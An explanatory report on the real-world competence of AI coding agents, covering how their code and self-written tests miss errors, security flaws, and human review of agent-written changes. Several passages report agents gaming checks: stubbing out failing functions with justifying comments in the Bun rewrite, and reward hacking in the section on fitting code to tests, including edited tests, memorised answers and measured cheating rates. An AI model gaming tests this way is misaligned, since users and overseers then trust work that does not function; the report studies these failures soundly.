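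In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest. None of the six, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, met the employee standard on any task. Hong and colleagues point out that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results at work, because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

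A model can get most of a task right and still fall short of the standard. For example, a research article can have accurate figures, clean charts and sensible paragraphs but need rewriting because it mentions the main finding only in one line near the end. The model can't test for this, so it has to judge what matters to the reader, as does the person who grades the article.

### A checkable target and a complete description

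The Bun agents had a target that a program could check and a nearly complete description of what to build, both of which the models in Epoch's test mostly lacked. The comparison isn't controlled, because the Bun agents also had a large budget and the software's creator watching them. But METR's results follow the same pattern, with models scoring well on software tasks that a program can mark and worse where success is a matter of judgement.

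Part of the reason is probably how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America notes that this works well for code and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A checkable goal also helps when the model does the job, because it can use each failure to improve its next attempt.

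A checkable target isn't enough if it leaves out something that matters. At one point in the Bun rewrite, Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile. Some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

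A complete description isn't enough by itself either. The Chat2Workflow instructions were unambiguous, but even the best model in the main test got about 40% of the test cases wrong. The models in that test wrote each workflow in one go without running it. If they had been able to run it on an example with a known answer, they might have caught some of these failures.

For the invoice workflow, "send me the ones that don't match" leaves out most of what the builder needs. A usable description would cover at least these points:

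- how far a price or total may differ from the order
- what happens when the goods have arrived but the warehouse has not recorded them
- how to treat credit notes, foreign currencies and shipping charges
- what to do with an invoice that has no order number
- who receives the exceptions, and what they need to see to decide

The company can also give the agent past invoices to test its code on, including some awkward ones, with the correct decision for each. The agent can then run its code on them and investigate any decisions that differ. Somebody should check the old decisions first, since a clerk may have approved an invoice by mistake and the agent would then write code that repeats the mistake.

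A model can help write the description. Sumner's porting guide came out of a conversation with Claude. An agent could similarly question the accounts team before writing any code, as *AppSci-Bench* requires.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents as able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

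Accounts departments often have rules that nobody has written down. A clerk may know that one supplier always bills shipping a week after the goods, but may not think to mention it when asked how invoices work. The agent could easily build a workflow that handles every example correctly but flags that supplier's shipping bill each month as an invoice without an order.

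## Testing model-written automation and the errors that tests miss

A test suite would reveal the problem with the shipping bills only if one of its tests included such a bill. A test can miss an error because its input doesn't trigger the error or because its expected result is wrong. Wrong expected results are a particular risk when the model that wrote the code also writes the tests.

### An invoice routine that ignores refunds

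Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a routine that works out how much it owes a supplier. The supplier has sent invoices for $500 and $300 and a refund of $100, which the accounts record as a negative amount. The company therefore owes $700. The agent writes this Python code:

```
def amount_owed(documents):
    total = 0
    for document in documents:
        if document.amount > 0:
            total = total + document.amount
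    return total
```

The condition in the fourth line, which looks like a sensible guard against bad data, also skips refunds, so the routine returns $800 and the company overpays by $100.

The agent then writes three tests, and the routine passes all of them:

- with no documents, the company owes $0
- with one invoice for $500, it owes $500
- with invoices for $500 and $300, it owes $800

These tests run every line of the routine, so its statement coverage (the share of statements that the tests run) is 100%. A test that uses both invoices and the refund exposes the mistake, because the routine should return $700 but returns $800.

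Branch coverage, a stricter measure, requires tests for both outcomes of every condition, so the suite would need a document that the routine skips. If the agent took the expected result from what the code does, it could meet that requirement with the same three documents and an expected result of $800. Branch coverage would then also be 100%, and the tests would pass despite the mistake.

### Why a model's tests can share its mistake

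When a model writes tests after the code in the same session, its prompt contains the code and the interpretation of the request that the code is based on. If the model took "amount owed" to mean the sum of the invoices, its tests will probably use the same meaning.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well language models' tests catch faults in the models' own code. They had five models write short programs, kept the faulty ones whose faults weren't too easy to catch, and asked the model that wrote each program to write tests for it. Tests written after the code in the same session found about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new session with only the task description found 25%.

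Giving the models both the description and the code was hardly better than giving them the code alone, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check the finished tests did not close the gap. Coverage did not explain the gap either, since nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately how often tests trigger a fault and how often they detect it. They collected 6,066 faulty programs and chose tests that maximised coverage. Depending on the type of coverage, the tests made 32% to 39% of the programs produce a wrong output, but failed on only 1% to 2%. The other wrong outputs went undetected because the tests' expected results did not flag them. When models wrote the expected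 results from the task description instead, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

These rates don't apply to model-written code in general, because Hamidi and colleagues first removed more than 43,000 faulty programs that almost any test would have caught, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. The two studies also share two authors and the same five models, which are small or fairly old, so stronger models may do better. But *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also reports poor bug detection. When models wrote tests from buggy code, on average only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

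*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage can indicate how well a suite detects bugs if the model wrote the tests from correct code, but indicates little if the code already contained the bug. A team testing a new program doesn't know whether its code is correct, so high coverage is poor evidence that it is.

### Kinds of error

The refund mistake is a missing edge case, one of seven kinds of error worth distinguishing because different checks catch different kinds. Zhong and colleagues grouped errors in workflow diagrams by where the diagram goes wrong, while these seven kinds also apply to ordinary code.

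| Error | Example | How it shows | Check likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement | The company accepts prices up to 8% above the order, and the code accepts prices up to $8 above it | Wrong decisions with no error message | Examples from someone who knows the rule |
| Missing edge case | The routine skips refunds | Wrong results on unusual documents | Property-based tests or a run on past data |
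| Invented interface | The code calls a function that the accounting software doesn't have | An error when the program is built or reaches that line | The compiler, or any test that runs the line |
| Missing failure handling | The order system doesn't reply, and the code treats the invoice as having no discrepancies | Nothing until the order system fails | A test that breaks the connection on purpose |
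| Security flaw | The code inserts the supplier's name into a database command, so a crafted name can change the command | Nothing in normal use | Simulated attacks and security scans |
| Needless duplication | The agent writes a second currency converter instead of using the existing one | Totals disagree after someone updates only one converter | A duplicate-code detector or a reviewer |
| Solution fitted to the test | The code returns $700 whenever it receives the three documents in the test | Tests pass, and similar inputs fail | Hidden tests with different values |

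Invented interfaces are the easiest of these to catch, unless the faulty line is in a branch that rarely runs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written versions of 212 real changes to open-source projects with the human originals. Some of the model-written code did not compile because it used names that did not exist. Other patches fixed only part of the problem, and some changed nothing. Even an empty patch can pass a test suite if no test covers the bug. The models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models probably invent fewer names.

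Duplication is hard to detect by testing because both copies may work. Some indirect evidence suggests that agents add code that doesn't last. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Among the named items, such as functions, that developers later removed, those added by agents had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. Some of the removed code may have been redundant, but some may have been meant to be temporary.

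### Agents' changes compared with people's

Studies of real projects have mostly found that accepted changes by agents cause about as much trouble as accepted changes by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot did not differ significantly from the human rate.

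Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes to the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change. The agents also didn't get the same work as the people. Developers may give an agent small, well-defined jobs and keep the difficult ones for themselves, which would make the agent's record look better.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with the same number by people in popular Python projects. They traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain such a change at every stage of the projects, but the difference was negligible, and statistically significant only in the last stage. The method counts only bugs that someone has fixed, so it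 misses silent defects.

Both university studies used the same public collection of agents' pull requests and followed up only changes that a project had accepted, so they left out the many faulty proposals that were never accepted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that most rejected pull requests by agents failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other proposals, or the software no longer built or passed its tests.

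Agents' results look worse when the code has passed its tests but nobody has reviewed it yet. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 model-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses the projects' tests to check models' fixes for real reported problems.

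Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem.

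The newest models in this study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which a human contributor would normally have. METR therefore doesn't conclude that models are incapable of passing review.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict for a benchmark, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR found little sign of this in its sample. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

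*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 accepted Java pull requests and found that, within a given project, those made with an agent's help changed test code more often than those made by people alone. It is still unclear whether agents' tests are better or worse than people's.

### Security flaws

A security flaw usually has no effect until someone attacks the program, so a program with one can pass all its ordinary tests. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and also attacked it while it was running.

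Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1% of all tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model, Qwen3.8-Max, finished in the middle of the group.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files in YAML, a common text format for data. It wrote a 207-line program, tested it 33 ways and fixed a fault in how it handled corrupt archives. The program passed all 14 hidden tests of its function but failed all four security tests. It read the files with a YAML library's default settings, which allow an uploaded file to specify what kinds of objects the program creates. An attacker can exploit this. Two other models used the library's safe setting and passed every test.

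The models did best at avoiding flaws that careful programming prevents anyway, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They almost never produced secure code when security depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a page may reveal. For example, a page that shows suppliers the status of their invoices might also send out bank details, and nothing in the code would mark that as an error.

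Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to each task asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, but by only about one point for the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 46.2%, so it still failed on more than half the tasks.

These rates come from places where real programmers had already made a serious mistake, and would be lower for ordinary code. Kraishan searched everyday pull requests for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code. Of the pull requests written by agents, 2.9% contained at least one such pattern, compared with 4.6% of those written by people. However, pattern searches miss many flaws, including missing checks.

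Existing code in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but did not remove it.

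When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own unsafe code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate request to look for security flaws is an easy check to add. Using a different model for this review may also help, because the six models in Wu and colleagues' tests succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six produced working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model.

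### Fitting the code to the tests

An agent that keeps working until its tests pass can make them pass by solving the problem or by exploiting a weakness in the tests. Researchers call such exploits reward hacking. In the refund example, the agent could write a special case for the three documents in the failing test, or change the expected result from $700 to $800.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check the same features in combination. For example, an invoice program might have visible tests for refunds and for foreign currencies, and a hidden test for a refund in euros.

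All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden ones. On tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden test results was 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. More rounds of work did not reliably reduce the gap. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

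Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because an agent may build each feature without gaming the tests and still fail to make the features work together. Either way, the user gets a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

A clearer way to detect cheating is to include a test that no honest solution can pass. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), one of five tests contradicts the written specification. The specification might require the program to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, while the test expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent counts as cheating if it edits the test file, or if its program passes the contradictory test after the researchers restore the original file.

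*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's own test of this kind. The model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it.

These rates don't show how often a model would cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some cheating on solvable problems too. It also notes that an agent correcting a wrong test breaks its instructions but may be doing what the user would want. In real work, the agent would do better to leave the test failing and report the conflict, so that someone can decide which is right.

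### Tests that find more

The simplest improvement is to have somebody else write the tests from the requirement. For the refund routine, a clerk could list a few suppliers' documents and the amount owed to each without seeing the code. If a model has to write the tests, a new session given only the requirement is better than the one that produced the code. Even then, the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment missed three-quarters of the faults.

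The company should also keep some of these examples hidden from the agent. Code with a special case for the visible documents would then fail on the hidden ones. Hidden tests stop catching this if someone shows the agent each failure and asks for a fix, so the company needs new ones from time to time. They can also miss errors, and *EvilGenie* describes wrong solutions that passed hidden tests.

A property-based test checks a rule on many automatically generated inputs. One rule for the refund routine is that adding a refund must lower the total by the amount of the refund. The tester doesn't have to work out the right total for any list of documents. The testing software generates lists, finds one on which the routine breaks the rule and reduces it to a simple case, perhaps a single refund of one cent. The choice of rule matters, however, because the faulty routine satisfies some rules,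 such as the rule that the order of the documents must not affect the total.

Agents can write useful tests of this kind. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used an agent to test ten widely used programs, including two compilers and two databases. They sent the developers 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 described bugs that other people had also reported. The developers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and the rest await a reply.

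About 78% of the tests checked something stated in the program's documentation, so a company whose rules aren't written down would get less from this method. Someone also has to check the reports. Maaz and DeVoe (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, found that 56% of the reports they reviewed from an earlier version of the agent described real bugs. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), researchers planted bugs that broke documented rules in Python libraries, and the best agent found 83% of them.

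Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with a small deliberate change, and runs the tests on each copy. If every test still passes, the suite hasn't noticed the change. One copy of the refund routine might leave out the condition and add every amount, including negative ones. The three original tests would pass on this copy too, which would show that none of them covers refunds. (The altered copy happens to be the correct program.)

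But if the suite also contained the mistaken test that expects $800, that test would fail on the altered copy, and the tool would count that failure as a success. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the program, which doesn't establish that the original program is right.

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *TestSuiteBench* by using 165 open-source applications as the standard of correctness. They made an average of 74 broken copies of each application, each violating one requirement. Agents then wrote tests from a detailed specification without seeing the code. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that caught 55.5% of the broken copies. Yet the programs it wrote from the specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

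The weak tests were mostly valid but covered too few combinations of inputs. In one case, a command had to accept several files, and the broken copy ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one file, so the broken copy passed. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to its highest increased the share of broken copies its tests caught from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost.

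After rewriting a program, a company can run the old and new versions on past documents and compare the results. This can reveal cases that nobody thought to test, but only if the sample is large enough to include them. If one document in 200 is a refund, a random sample of 100 documents has a 61% chance of containing none, while a sample of 1,000 has a chance of less than 1%. Past documents won't show how the new program behaves when another system fails, so the team has to test that separately, for example by cutting the connection to that system in a sandbox.

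Formal proof can cover every possible input, not just a sample. The team writes the requirement in mathematical form, such as "for every list of documents, the result equals the sum of their amounts", and a proof checker such as Lean checks a proof that the code always meets it. The faulty routine can't be proved correct, because any refund is a counterexample. This approach suits arithmetic and exact rules, such as who may approve which amounts. It can't establish that a program flags every invoice that "looks suspicious" unless someone first defines that phrase exactly.

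The proof also depends on the requirement being right. If a model writes the requirement as "the sum of the positive amounts", the faulty routine meets it. Someone who knows that refunds reduce what the company owes still has to read the requirement.

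## Reviewing changes before they are accepted

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request with the faulty refund routine and its three tests, which all pass despite the fault. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to think to check refunds, then trace one through the code or run the routine on one. The reviewer also has to recognise that $800 is wrong and check that the corrected routine returns $700.

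Someone writing the routine by hand has to decide how to handle negative amounts, and may remember refunds while doing so. A reviewer sees only the finished condition and has to work out its purpose. Because it looks like a guard against bad data, the reviewer may well accept it without thinking of refunds.

Reviewers can ask the author about a puzzling line, but this works less well if an agent wrote the code and the person submitting it has not read it closely. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 49% said that authors were unable to explain a change more often than before AI tools, and 26% said this happened less often. One developer they interviewed described a change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail.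 The team noticed only after accepting the change.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the extra work reviewers do when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or a person who takes responsibility for it.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch errors that the supplied checks miss. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect and failed the checks, and in two it had a silent defect and passed them. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

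One of the silent defects was almost the same as the refund mistake. The code added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43.

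| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that failed just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 | 6 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by other routes, without a check aimed at the requirements.)

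More than half of the failures came from participants making generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. These participants needed a better idea of what could be wrong. Telling them to check the code would have achieved little, since they were already doing so. In five other attempts, participants had evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

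Participants seldom suspected they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence across all the failures was nearly as high as when they succeeded. A team therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which changes need a second look. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

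Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowing how to use an agent doesn't seem to replace the ability to judge its code.

The participants did the tasks in two rounds, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check something in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often. Learning about their own misses may have helped, but so may practice, and no comparison group went without the feedback.

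The sample was only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the results depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund mistake, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall 39% is therefore not a reliable guide to how many defects a company's own reviewers would catch. Professionals usually know their project better and have more at stake. But each task was a single function, while a real pull request may change dozens of files. A third of the tasks also had a silent defect, and people who encounter such defects less often may look less carefully for them.

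### Automation bias and complacency

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports similar lapses in aviation experiments. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it rose and fell. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

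Complacency here means paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. It arises both from trusting the system and from having other things to do, so it is a risk for reviewers who also have their own code to write.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment on automation bias. Students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, a mistake psychologists call an omission error. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also made commission errors, following its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

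Omission and commission errors both recur in code review. Passing tests can lead to omission errors, just as an aid that raises no alarm can. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues explained that when the tests and the supplied checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." As an example of a commission error, a developer told Newman and colleagues that code authors introduce new problems when they follow comments from AI reviewers that look sensible but are wrong.

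A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came right after one with failing checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When they did a task with correct code in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people had that task in between, so the difference could easily be chance, but it fits the 1993 finding that people watch a system more closely when its reliability varies.

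In the flight experiments, the contrary evidence was on the display, and people only had to look at it. Code review is harder in this important respect, because the reviewer of the refund routine has to create the evidence by thinking of a refund and working out the right total.

Adding a second person may not help much. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone. Requiring another signature, as in Amazon's disputed sign-off rule, could therefore achieve less than it appears to unless the second person checks something different.

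### Four forms of oversight

Reviewing finished code is only part of how developers oversee agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025. All used agents regularly, most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing its work afterward.

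Prior limits are the settings and standing instructions that a developer gives an agent before it starts any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. Even developers who wrote detailed instructions could not rely on the agent to follow them.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes the code. They might decide how data will move through the program and divide the work into parts that they can test separately. One developer would write the few crucial lines by hand if the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. It was hard to know how much to explain, since an agent may not infer things that seem obvious to a person.

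Live monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. These developers rarely did it, probably because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. They glanced at the logs or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. (Permission prompts also put a person into the run, but they ask about one action at a time.)

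The developers discussed reviewing code after the agent had written it more than any other form of oversight. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was especially tiresome when it led to corrections, because the agent might change other code while fixing the fault, and the developer then had to reread everything.

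To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code and the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well

The last of these leads developers to scrutinize changes least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking the lines "looked legit".

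Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than people can examine in full. That seems to explain why developers use them, but the experiment with silent defects shows that the second shortcut can fail badly.

### How review limits output

If people still review every change, the time they spend reviewing limits how much faster coding can raise a team's output. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours for a colleague to review, eight hours in total. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls to three hours, and the team can produce about 2.7 times as many changes, even though each takes a sixth of the time to write. Even if writing took no time, output could rise only fourfold.

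METR's 2025 trial gave early evidence that AI tools might not save time overall. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the models' suggestions, so they spent some time reading code they then discarded. In a post on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

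The slowdown in METR's first trial is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR estimated that AI reduced time per task by 18% for developers from that trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

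Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time accurately when developers ran several agents at once.

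By November 2026, METR was trying out comparing AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had to make a script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Timing the script is enough to measure success on this task, so the result doesn't show how much faster people finish work that a colleague has to review.

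*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to track 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly doubled that number. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

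The company coped largely by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to acceptance, though that figure includes time waiting.

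Output may rise less at companies that don't loosen review in this way. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 firms and found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms released. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on the study. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The firms chose whether and when to adopt agents, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

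In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of reviewers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI tools arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

People also do a lot besides review, such as directing the AI and writing code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Because the 88% includes this other work, it doesn't show how much time review took. It also doesn't mean that the other 12% went into production unreviewed.

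### Ways to make review more effective

Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures their teams had used or they had seen others use, and which two had helped most.

| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
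| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

The last column favours common measures, because people were unlikely to choose one they had never seen. Only 11% chose size limits, but that is about six in ten of the people who had seen them used, nearly the same proportion as for self-review. All these figures reflect opinions about what helps. Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures led reviewers to catch more errors.

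Smaller changes are easier to understand, but 47% of the developers said that at least half of the changes they reviewed were too large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. Small size isn't enough by itself, since participants in the silent-defect experiment missed most of the defects in code consisting of one function. Splitting a change can also hide faults in how the parts work together.

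Reviewing a plan before the agent writes any code can catch a misread requirement while it is still easy to correct. If the plan for the refund routine includes the step "add up all positive amounts", someone in accounts could spot the mistake without reading Python. The reviewer still has to check the finished code in some way, because the agent may depart from the plan or the plan may leave out refunds.

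Another approach is to match the depth of review to the damage a mistake could do. A change to the colour of a button needs less attention than one to the payment calculation. Many reviewers used to judge risk partly by the author's record, but one developer told Newman et al. that this no longer works, because every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code. It is safer to judge risk by what the code can affect. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. However, people may misjudge the risk, since a change to a shared date function can look trivial and still affect every payment.

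The measure that most directly addresses the failures in the silent-defect experiment is a written check for each requirement. The author lists the requirements and gives an example for each that would fail if the code ignored it. For the refund routine, part of the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds reduce the amount owed | Invoice for $500, refund of $500 | $0 |
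| Refunds count even if they exceed the invoices | Invoice for $100, refund of $300 | The supplier owes $200 |
| The routine counts each invoice once | The same $500 invoice twice | $500 |

The reviewer can then look for missing requirements and wrong expected results, which takes knowledge of the business more than skill at reading code. In the experiment, 23 of the 43 failures came from checks that weren't aimed at any requirement, so a list like this ought to help, but nobody has tested it in a comparable experiment. The participants already had a written list of requirements, so any benefit would have to come from the examples.

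### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and comments on possible faults. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had themselves used AI to review code. They most often used it to understand a change (79% of those asked), and 23% let AI post its comments unedited.

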